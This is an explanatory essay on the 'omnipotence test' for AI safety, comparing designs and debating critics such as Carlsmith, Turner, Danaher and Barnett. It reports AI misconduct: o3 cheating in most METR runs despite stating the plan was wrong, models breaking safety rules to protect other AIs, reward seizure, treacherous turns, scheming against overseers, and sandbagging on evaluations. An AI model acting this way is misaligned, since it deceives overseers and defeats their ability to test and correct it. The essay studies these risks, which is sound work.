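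Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. Contextualization rewrites the training data so that each claim has a source. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, and the system has to infer whether the Earth is flat. A text that expresses a wish becomes evidence about its writer instead of a pattern to imitate. Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a prediction for what it causes. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, and even choosing between versions of the system by how well they did after release.

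Without the second feature, a predictor could learn to make its forecasts come true. Suppose that if the system publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, customers will panic and the bank will fail, but otherwise it will survive. Forecasts of 95% and 2% might then both be accurate if published. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking, for each possible answer, what would happen if the system gave it. They say that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. When more than one forecast would be accurate if published, they suggest choosing among them without regard to consequences. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would also allow separate, audited code to choose the safer forecast.

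#### How likely is a hidden goal?

The same paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The researchers sort predictors into groups by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is hard, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

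Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it does assume independence. If one mistaken belief caused all the errors, such as the belief that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, the relevant probability would be that of the predictor holding that belief. They have a better reason for expecting C to be small, which is that training that gets no feedback from the consequences of predictions has no direct way to select for harmful ones.

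Small risks can also add up across many answers. The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold, compared with staying silent. If the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01, and the effects add, the odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million harm then becomes about 2% likely. The paper says that designers must check or assume that risks do not accumulate in this way.

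#### The predictor and the agent it guards

The guarantee is relative to what the data support, so the system may miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. Because more knowledge would help, this limitation is more of a problem for Garrabrant's standard of robustness to scaling down than for the omnipotence test.

The verdict changes if the predictor serves as a guardrail for an agent that has goals. An agent that searches for actions that serve its goals may find ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as trained attackers found positions that KataGo misjudged. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. Proponents answer that people will build agents anyway, and that a guardrail without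 goals of its own is more trustworthy than one that might side with the agent.

This design is still being developed. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm for it.

### A language-model agent

The agents that companies deploy in 2026 start as networks that predict human text. People compare the network's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to get higher scores from the reward model. Developers also write principles, such as how to handle honesty or dangerous requests, and train the network on answers graded against those principles. They then give the network tools and permissions, and add monitors.

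To work out x*, somebody needs to know U. For these agents there are several candidates, and they lead to different verdicts.

| If the agent's goal were | With unlimited power it would |
|---|---|
| A high score from the reward model | Produce whatever scores highest, or take control of the scoring |
| The approval of human raters | Change what the raters see, or the raters themselves |
| To act as the people in its training text would | Do whatever those people would do with unlimited power |
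| To follow the written principles as intended | Probably behave well, or stop and ask |
| Some other product of training | Do something nobody can work out in advance |

The agent may also have no single goal. Its goals can't be inferred from the training procedure alone, because a network trained for reward need not end up pursuing reward. For example, one game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right.

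There are specific reasons to worry about the designs in the first three rows. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an AI that can seize control of its reward will get the most reward by doing so and then protecting itself. Human feedback depends on raters noticing what is wrong. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a novel-writing AI that plagiarizes, since plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. For imitation, *AI Safety* cites models that broke safety rules to protect other AIs, though no user had given them a reason to. One possible explanation is that the models copied human drives.

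Unlike a utility function, the written principles describe considerations in ordinary language, and the trained network determines what the agent does with them. An agent can state a principle correctly and still break it, as o3 did when it told METR that a plan went against the user's intentions and then cheated in most runs. An agent with a principle such as "ask before doing anything drastic" would pass the test if the principle still governed its behavior when it had unlimited power. Training examples can't show whether it would, because no agent has had unlimited power in training.

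Developers can approximate the test by removing limits one at a time in a simulation, for instance by giving the agent administrator rights or telling it that nobody is watching. In the 2026 incidents, a configuration error removed one such limit by connecting Claude models' security exercises to the internet. Safety in those exercises had depended on that limit. The incidents are weaker evidence about the models' goals, because the exercises called for attacks. A simulation can also mislead developers if the model recognizes it as a test.

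Defenders of these agents can reply that the test assumes a maximizer, and that nobody has shown a trained network to be one. They can also cite Barnett's evidence from obedient language models. These are good reasons not to assume that the agents fail, but they don't show that the agents pass, because mild behavior may partly reflect limited ability. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many AI systems were "mild optimizers" only because they lacked resources and capabilities, and the agents of 2026 have far more of both. Yudkowsky's literal reading requires a reasonable expectation of safety in advance, so an agent that nobody can assess has not met the standard.

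### The six verdicts

| Design | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with penalty terms | Fails | It would pass only if the penalties covered every harmful option that would otherwise win |
| Satisficer | Fails | It would pass only if something other than the threshold ruled out extreme plans |
| AI restricted to approved plans | Passes by leaving new options unused | The check on what counts as approved must hold for plans nobody has imagined |
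| Quantilizer | Passes for new knowledge and new options, up to a factor of 1/q; fails if familiar actions become far more powerful | The trusted distribution must stay safe, and the bound must cover whole plans |
| Scientist AI | The predictor passes; a system that combines it with an agent may not | Training must leave no hidden goal, and the guardrail must withstand the agent's search |
| Language-model agent | Unknown, which counts as a failure on the literal reading | What the network learned, and whether it still applies with powers absent from training |

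## Does the test ask for too much?

Narrow systems do best on the omnipotence test. Nobody has shown that the general-purpose agents that companies deploy would pass it. Critics conclude that the standard is too high or measures the wrong thing.

### Gaps that people can measure

In his exchange with Yudkowsky about an AI with one omniscient part, Christiano thought that whether designers should prepare for such large gaps between an AI's parts depends on how likely the gaps are. He anticipated that Yudkowsky might reply that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. Christiano did not find this compelling when people can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be. Similarly, engineers work out how much a bridge can carry and keep heavier trucks off it, rather than rejecting the bridge because an infinite load would break it.

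Yudkowsky proposed that the AI detect such a gap and stop, and he also asked what would keep it safe without that check. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the situation unlikely but had not said it would be safe.

Yudkowsky's proposal uses Christiano's own premise. If designers know how large a gap is safe, they can build a check for it, and a system that reliably stops when the gap reaches that size passes the test. The remaining dispute is over whether the check is worth building and whether anyone can measure the gap.

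The Go experiments suggest that an attacker's relevant strength is hard to measure. An attacker that loses to amateurs beat a superhuman program because it was good at finding that program's particular mistakes. Comparing their overall playing strength would have put the program safely ahead.

Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured something closer to this by attacking language models that classify text. The attacks' success rate rose smoothly as the attackers used more computing power, even against models trained to resist attack. Attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did in every model studied, although the trends suggest that larger models with this training might eventually favor the defense. The smooth curves support Christiano's view, because developers can use them to estimate how much attack a model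 withstands. But the curves describe known attacks, and a new kind of attack could shift them.

### Minds that do not look for their own weak points

Some arguments, drugs and temptations can corrupt people's values. Those values still work well enough, partly because people don't spend their lives searching for whatever would most distort their judgment. An AI that also didn't search for such things might not need a goal that gives the right answer for every possible outcome.

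The alignment researcher Alex Turner developed this objection. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) gives the example of a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want plans that she would rate as hard work. At first the hardworking son and the approval-seeking son behave alike. Then the approval-seeking son notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Much later, he works out that a strange series of symbols on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The hardworking son has no reason to look for such symbols, since writing them isn't hard work.

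The approval-seeking son has the same fault as the smile-maximizer, and Turner and Baker cite Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle against the son's design. They blame the design rather than the complexity of human values, because a capable enough planner would also fool a grader that rated plans for a simple goal, such as petting dogs or planting flowers. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally capable planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner.

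Turner disagrees with Yudkowsky about the hardworking son. In a follow-up essay, he describes values as large collections of small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes candy might have thousands of these influences and would still like candy after losing a few. Such a mind need not score every outcome, so Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask what would maximize the person's liking for candy. If he is right, the top-scoring outcome x* in the omnipotence test does not exist for this kind of mind.

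A mind that can think about its own thinking can guard against its failures. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays in a particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he will keep away from the house and try to change.

The reply is that an AI can exploit errors in its values without meaning to, through ordinary search. Suppose the hardworking son's idea of hard work gives slightly too much credit for hours at a desk. If he compares three plans for the evening, he may pick one that is a little too long, but if he compares a million, he may find one that fills every waking hour and teaches him nothing. His motive is the same in both cases, but the optimizer's curse gets stronger with more options.

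Turner accepts that the curse comes in degrees. A researcher choosing among three projects may undervalue one because of a bad mood, but Turner doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal. He also expects a reflective AI to avoid ways of planning that would fool it, since being fooled would get it less of what it wants. This protects the AI from errors it would recognize as errors. It does not help if the AI's concept of hard work really includes the empty hours, because the AI would then not recognize what people consider a mistake.

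Turner also admits that he has no satisfactory pseudocode for a reflective planner, and that the hardworking son is still vulnerable to somebody else who controls what he sees. Turner's essays therefore give a reason to look for designs that don't maximize a score, but they don't provide a design that engineers could test.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that flaws in the helper systems developers use to train or check an AI are more worrying. An AI with good goals isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it. But an AI in training may have the ability and incentive to exploit its helper, and the article found some risk of this in every alignment approach it reviewed. Even an AI that never searches for flaws in its own values could have acquired those values by exploiting flaws in a helper.

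### People would fail too

Most people wouldn't trust anyone, including themselves, with omnipotence, yet they let others drive trucks, perform surgery and govern countries. If every surgeon would fail the test, failing it seems to be poor evidence that someone is unsafe to employ.

However, people's good behavior depends partly on their circumstances. As Carlsmith points out, most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them and face laws, social pressure and physical limits. Starting a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort for most, but nearly all would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Their restraint when power is hard to get is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if it were easy to get.

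Human limits are also much more stable than an AI's. A surgeon can't suddenly think a thousand times faster or work as ten thousand copies of herself, but an AI's speed, tools and number of copies can change overnight. A rule that would be absurd for surgeons may therefore be sensible for AI.

Developers can test an AI more thoroughly than a person, which may give them better grounds for trusting it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although nobody has tested this. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and rightly limited by ethics, whereas developers can put an AI through many controlled situations and see how each change in training alters its behavior. This advantage is smaller when models recognize that they are being tested. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people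 would trust an AI of about human ability more than a human to refuse a chance to take over the world. But he adds that doing as well as a human is not the standard that ultimately matters.

The test is easier for people to pass than the objection implies. A person would pass if they received unlimited power and reliably did nothing with it until others had agreed what to do. An AI could likewise stop and ask for guidance without sharing all its users' values. Carlsmith says, for example, that a house-cleaning robot doesn't need to know its users' political views.

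### Losing the lead

No design has clearly passed the test and also proved useful for a wide range of work. If careful developers wait for one, less careful developers may build powerful AI first. Companies do think about who is ahead. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes Anthropic as writing in April 2026 that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology."

Safer designs may also cost more to build and run. Carlsmith considers AI agents made of separate parts that reason in language people can read. He expects these designs to eventually carry a significant "tax", because developers could get the same ability faster and more cheaply by letting the parts share a memory that nobody can read.

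An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a careful developer can deploy an AI now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or wait for a design that passes the test and has a 2% risk. If it waits, there is a probability q that a careless rival deploys first, with a 40% risk. Waiting is safer if

2% × (1 − q) + 40% × q < 10%,

which means that q must be below about 21%. If the rival is more likely than that to get there first, insisting on the test increases the danger.

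This calculation assumes that deploying first keeps the rival from deploying at all. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the careful developer has only added its own 10% risk to the rival's. Anyone making the competitive argument therefore has to explain how the leader would use its lead to make other people's AI less dangerous. Carlsmith hopes the leader would have its AI systems do safety research.

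Yudkowsky seems to allow that deploying an AI that fails the test could sometimes be justified. The risk of mass death he was willing to accept in *AGI Ruin* could hardly meet the test's standard of reasonable expected safety. His two positions are compatible if the test is a rule for designing AIs and an emergency can justify using one that breaks it.

Developers could also accept the tax on only some systems. Carlsmith suggests that even occasional, very expensive work from an AI they had good reason to trust could help developers make cheaper systems safe. Developers might also use today's methods up to about human ability, then switch to a more transparent kind of AI before building superintelligence. Both plans limit the tax, but they still rely on the less transparent systems behaving well in the meantime.

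### Situations that will actually arise

Carlsmith (2021) proposes a lower standard. He calls an AI fully aligned if its goals don't lead it to misbehave on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if they don't lead it to misbehave on any input it will in fact receive. An input is information that reaches the AI through its intended channels, such as a text prompt. Changes to the network itself don't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal.

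Even full alignment is a weaker standard than the omnipotence test, because it concerns only the AI's current abilities. Carlsmith cites the test and says he means something different. He doubts that there is a single "omnipotent Joe," let alone a single omnipotent Coca-Cola company. Joe might use unlimited power one way if he gained it slowly among friends, and another way if he gained it by having his brain rebuilt. Carlsmith would instead ask whether good behavior survives a particular process of gaining ability, such as a certain kind of retraining.

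This objection is weak when the AI is a maximizer with a written goal, because the highest score on U is the same however the AI gets its power. It is much stronger when the AI is a trained network, because two ways of making the same network more capable could give it different goals. There would then be no single answer to what it would do with unlimited power.

Carlsmith took the argument further in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), shortly before he joined Anthropic. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI a messy mix of alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world of almost no value to people. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong long-term goal could end that way. But he thinks developers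 can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects chances to seize power, and that this approach leaves more room for error.

Carlsmith compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can recognize cats well and still produce something bizarre when it maximizes catlikeness. He thinks that rejecting dangerous actions is more like recognition. In another example, one AI values honesty and another values "schmonesty," which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The difference is catastrophic only if those cases come up and lead the AI to seize power. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that slightly wrong rules against seizing power would usually fail so badly.

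His argument is weakest for an AI that also pursues a long-term goal. Such an AI may look for a route to power that its rules don't cover, which he acknowledges as the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. With enough routes available, the AI might find one even if its rules matched human moral ideals exactly. The search then looks for cases at the boundary of each rule, so the task is no longer simple recognition. Making the rules absolute creates another problem. An AI that gave infinite weight to not lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it said would count as a lie.

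Practical alignment also depends on knowing which situations will arise. Such forecasts can fail, as when Anthropic's 2026 security exercises unexpectedly reached real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Carlsmith quotes, expect a superintelligence to face unfamiliar situations constantly, "just by virtue of being more intelligent and having more options."

Carlsmith answers that those two changes don't have to happen together. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more options. The omnipotence test makes both changes at once, so it doesn't account for any safety gained by separating them. But *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains that the separation gets harder to maintain. Even talking to a sufficiently manipulative AI might be dangerous, which would leave few harmless situations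 in which to study it.

Carlsmith calls it a red flag if an AI's goals would lead it to harm its makers in some physically possible situation, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how bad a sign this is. He still finds the prospect of superintelligent AI with alien drives extremely scary.

### What developers do now

Developers already deploy AI without showing that it would be safe at every level of ability. The 2024 guide *Safety Cases* says developers can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would prevent one, or that the system would not cause one even if it could. They also rely on external restraints, such as monitoring and restricted access.

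To argue inability, *Safety Cases* recommends that developers list the ways the AI might cause a catastrophe and devise test tasks it would have to be able to do before it could cause one. They then train the AI on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it has been hiding its ability or needs only a little practice. If it still fails, they have evidence that it can't cause the catastrophes they listed. They also have to show that it won't learn how during use. A margin of safety makes the argument stronger, for example if the AI fails even much easier versions of the tasks.

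The guide rates such arguments weak in scalability because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected developers to start with inability arguments and eventually outgrow them, but noted that the alternatives lacked established methods. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says arguments from control have a similar limit, because they assume that human testers can find attacks at least as good as the AI's own. That assumption is hard to justify once the AI is as skilled as human experts.

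The remaining argument is that the AI would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. This is close to the omnipotence test, except that the test assumes unlimited power. *Safety Cases* predicts that making a cautious argument of this kind for advanced AI will require fundamental research advances. So the test describes the kind of argument that developers expect to need later but mostly cannot make yet.

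Arguments from inability are also proving hard to support. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want), an AI would need at least basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the sources cited for different levels of situational awareness show at most that it matters for safety and comes in degrees, not that the "basic" level is the right threshold. The claim about stealth relied on a comparison with human employees, and assumed that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled of them from sabotaging or taking over their companies. The reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data to support this assumption.

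*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case with the same two conditions. One challenge it lists is that an AI without situational awareness could still do harm. It also predicts that any future version of the case would leave out the inability part.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows why developers may limit even a model that behaves well. On April 7, 2026, the company gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the system card, quoted by Huang in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, Anthropic also considered it the best-aligned model it had released, by almost every available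 measure. The same model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it worried about what people might do with it, so the restriction doesn't show that the company expected the model to pursue goals of its own. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should still treat the model as a case of possible loss of control. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses that risk from the model's training and from its abilities, including how well it keeps secrets and how much it can reason without writing anything down. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors training.

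### A graded version of the test

In a milder version of the omnipotence test, designers would ask how much more capable a system could become before its design fails, and compare this with the gain in capability they expect. Christiano's measurable gaps, Carlsmith's question about particular improvements and the margin of safety in *Safety Cases* all suggest this version.

Let c be the present level of some capability on which safety depends, such as speed. Let G be the largest number for which the AI stays safe, or fails safely, at every level from c up to G × c. The design passes if

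G > m × e,

where m is the factor by which the capability might grow before the next review, and e is the factor by which the designers might have underestimated it. The omnipotence test corresponds to an infinite m.

In the pause-button example, the AI needs an hour to do harm and the programmers need ten minutes to stop it, so the design works as long as the AI's speed increases less than sixfold. Suppose the AI might become twice as fast before the next review and might already be twice as fast as measured. Then m × e is 4, and the design passes. If the programmers wait longer between reviews, so that the AI might become four times as fast, m × e is 8 and the design fails. The design fails the full test in both cases.

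The requirement covers every level up to G × c because some designs fail only at intermediate levels, like the AI that would drug everybody while it was still unable to build a flourishing civilization.

| What safety depends on | Present state | Gain it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers pressing pause in time | The AI needs 60 minutes to do harm, and they need 10 to react | Any speedup of less than 6 times |
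| A rare disastrous option staying below a 0.1% risk per run | The AI samples 100 options, a 0.01% risk | About 10 times as many options |
| The AI not knowing about a euphoric drug | It has never read about one | Cannot be measured |
| The AI pausing when it gains an unapproved capability | It recognizes new capabilities | Any gain, if it still recognizes them |

The graded version suits speed and the number of options, which developers can measure and forecast. It does not suit ignorance of a particular fact, because the AI could learn the fact from a single article. Internet access is similar, since one mistake can change it from none to complete. Limits like these have no meaningful halfway point, so designers would do better to assume they are gone, as in the full test.

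With the full test, designers don't have to measure or predict how capable the AI is, but they may reject a design that would have been safe for years. They also have to reason about an omnipotent version of the AI, which may not be well defined. The graded version allows more designs, but designers must measure the AI again whenever it gets more training, better tools or better instructions. *Safety Cases* warns that new ways of using existing models, such as having them reason step by step, have greatly increased what they can do, and that advanced AI might deliberately perform badly when people measure it. Either could make e much larger than the designers assume.

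Small changes can also use up a margin together. If the AI becomes three times as fast, it needs 20 minutes to do harm, and the programmers still have ten minutes to spare. If its plans also become harder to understand, so that the programmers take twice as long to react, they have no time left.

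## Are the argument and the test unfalsifiable?

A claim about the world is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The threshold argument makes a claim about the world, so its supporters should be able to say what would make them abandon it. The omnipotence test is a rule for designers, so it can't be true or false. People should judge it by whether designers who follow it avoid failures, and by what they have to give up to follow it.

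The weakest version of the threshold argument is that a system can do good under a weak search and harm under a strong one. Simple calculations already prove that this can happen, so no experiment could refute it. A stronger version is that most of the dangerous failures of future AI will appear only above some level of search power. This could be false, but the level is unspecified, so when a system behaves well, a supporter can always reply that the level must be higher.

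### Skeptical theism

Danaher compares Bostrom's answer to the safety test objection with skeptical theism, a response to the argument that God probably doesn't exist because there is suffering. According to that argument, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit suffering only if some greater good required it. When a deer dies in a forest fire with nobody around, its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably serves none. Skeptical theists reject this last step. They say that people understand only a small part of what is good and bad, so their failure to see a reason for the suffering is not evidence that there is none.

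Developers who test an AI make a similar inference, from "it seems benevolent" to "it probably is." Bostrom replies that the AI may have long-term plans its testers can't detect. In both debates, someone defends a belief about a very powerful mind by arguing that people can understand little of it.

Danaher is sympathetic to the case for AI risk and wants to repair it, and he worries about what else Bostrom's reply commits people to. Critics of skeptical theism imagine somebody who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. Skeptical theists can't rule out that the child's suffering serves a greater good, so they seem to have no clear reason to help. Bostrom's reply also has the awkward consequence that even Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already have been hiding its intelligence in 2015.

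According to Danaher, this could lead to either of two opposite conclusions. The first is that the consequence is absurd, so people should revise the idea of a treacherous turn and continue cautious testing. David Hume argued that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people rightly ignore this doubt in daily life, and Bostrom may have only restated it for AI. The second is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, and that people should shut down AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He asks the participants to decide how probable a scenario must be before it matters, and suggests that a 5% or 10% risk of extinction may be enough but an infinitesimal one is not.

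The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of the charge. Hume's doubt applies equally to everything people observe, while a treacherous turn requires abilities that engineers in 2015 had good reason to think self-driving cars lacked. Danaher himself mentions a difference that favors Bostrom. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of God's intentions, but tests in a sealed environment show only a little of what an AI might do.

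### The con man's five-dollar bills

Yudkowsky replies with an example. Suppose somebody is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let them steal ten billion from you if they were a con man. To reassure yourself, you spend Tuesday asking them for five-dollar bills, and they give you one every time. An altruist and a con man are about equally likely to hand over each bill, so even a hundred bills are almost no evidence of which one you're dealing with.

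He also rejects the comparison with theism. People can imagine being a con man and realize they would act friendly, so someone who suspects a con can predict the friendliness in advance. But someone who had never heard of smallpox would not expect a benevolent God to create it, and could reconcile the two only with a strained explanation afterward. This difference makes the suspicion of a deceptive AI more reasonable than skeptical theism.

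But it does not fully answer Danaher's complaint that no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees only about evidence from the short-term behavior of an AI that can plan strategically. He says evidence against a treacherous turn will have to come from elsewhere, and suggests a permanent log of the AI's thoughts that would record its first intention to hide them. Similarly, a cautious investor might deal only with an entrepreneur who had worn a thought recorder since birth.

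Bostrom comes close to excluding that evidence too. In passages Danaher quotes, Bostrom suggests that a clever enough AI would realize that people might be monitoring its thoughts and adjust them, or would quickly hide that it had thought of deceiving anyone. If supporters say this about every possible record of an AI's thinking, Danaher's charge applies in full. To avoid it, they have to say which records would reassure them.

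Outward behavior is also better evidence if the con man is clumsy. Suppose that each time he is asked, he has a one-in-fifty chance of failing to hand over the money. He would then get through a hundred requests without a refusal only 13% of the time, so that record would be about 7.5 times as likely from an altruist. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are fairly bad at it. Good behavior should therefore be informative for a while, although MIRI warns that some observers will see the clumsy attempts and conclude that the plotting is harmless.

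The con man example covers only deception. A log of the AI's thoughts would not reveal a failure that comes purely from having more options, so researchers can test for that only by giving the AI new options somewhere safe.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes a broader complaint than Danaher's paper. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose thesis is that AIs with alien drives will kill everyone once they are more powerful than people. That thesis goes well beyond the threshold argument.

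Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory of how training shapes goals make some predictions about existing systems, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none. They don't ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly, and many goals could produce that behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that many goals, including poisoning everyone, are also compatible with a coworker bringing homemade cookies to the office, but nobody should believe the coworker plans to poison people without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, yet said afterward that their theories had always allowed for this.

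In both the cookie and the five-dollar-bill examples, the behavior is equally likely under the innocent and the sinister explanation, so it shouldn't change what people believe. The examples seem to support opposite conclusions only because poisoners are rare among coworkers, while con men are common among strangers who promise a billion dollars. Nobody has a comparable base rate for superintelligent AI, so neither example shows how suspicious people should be of it.

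#### Evidence that both sides claim

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists cases such as an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic and chatbots that drove users to delusion. It presents them as just what the theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the listed behaviors are distinctly human. They say that when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, for example, it was imitating a kind of antisemitism that real people have. S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, counters with GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. This dispute can't settle much, because neither side said what would count as alien before the behavior occurred.

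Anyone who counts an AI's bad behavior as evidence for a theory must also count its good behavior as evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give full weight to ChatGPT's flattery while dismissing its politeness as a product of training, since the flattery came from training too.

#### Replies to the essay

S.K. argues that no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This explains why an absence of plots is weak evidence of safety. But it also means that this part of the theory makes no prediction about current models, so the complaint that it is unfalsifiable is partly right.

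A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay defends purely logical arguments. The commenter says that if there are good reasons to expect a behavior only from very capable systems, it is silly to object that nobody has observed it yet. That is fair, but a logical argument still needs true premises, and researchers can test many of them on existing systems. For example, the threshold argument assumes that proxies contain large errors and that a strong search finds them. Experiments with Go programs and learned reward models provide direct evidence about both assumptions.

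Yudkowsky has also replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course, which is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in 10¹⁷. Physicists know this because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of similar atoms, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligent AI. In other cases, a good theory of how a process ends also predicts its earlier stages. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before it hits.

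A review in Lawfare is milder, calling the book's thesis unproven because it depends on questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle and perhaps cannot: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. An unproven claim may still be testable, and people can already study the last of these questions.

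The critics' position is also hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They cite how much more controllable OpenAI's models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Every problem that developers fix seems to confirm this view, and only a failure too severe to fix would clearly refute it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an essay that accepts the complaint about falsifiability, adds that skeptics also disagree among themselves about why AI will turn out safe.

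### Whether a test would come in time

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this problem on Arbital in March 2016. Christiano wanted to turn almost every safety problem into a learning problem. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. He said it was an empirical question which of these problems would be hard to learn. He expected Yudkowsky to disagree about the answer, but hoped they could agree that the question was empirical.

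Yudkowsky (2016) worried that they might not be able to test the difference in their opinions before the "mission-critical stage." He imagined two possible results:

| Result with simple systems | Christiano's likely response | Yudkowsky's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| They learn the wrong thing | Better prediction will fix it | The world may end before then |
| They learn the concept perfectly | A superhuman system would also generalize well, even to very different cases | The test cases were too similar to the training cases |

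Neither result would have changed either man's mind, but that doesn't mean the question has no answer. If Yudkowsky is right, a powerful enough system will eventually show it, too late for people to use the information. Even if his claim is false, it might be impossible to test safely. He did not treat this as a reason to abandon experiments, and said he was not against trying both approaches in parallel.

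*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes a related difficulty with formal models. It examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The paper identifies conditions that a model must meet to be informative about arguments for the hypothesis, then raises the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the relevant dynamics, whether or not the danger is real. The toy example with one disastrous option in a million has a similar limitation. It assumes that the disastrous option exists, so the calculation shows how the risk grows with search, but not whether a real system has such an option.

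### How earlier predictions fared

Several of Yudkowsky's predictions with specific dates were wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010," though it adds that a serial doom-monger can still turn out to be right. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists another early error, a forecast that the singularity would arrive by 2021. It also credits him with winning a bet against Christiano about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These predictions are a reason to distrust his dates, but none concerned failures that appear only above some level of search power.

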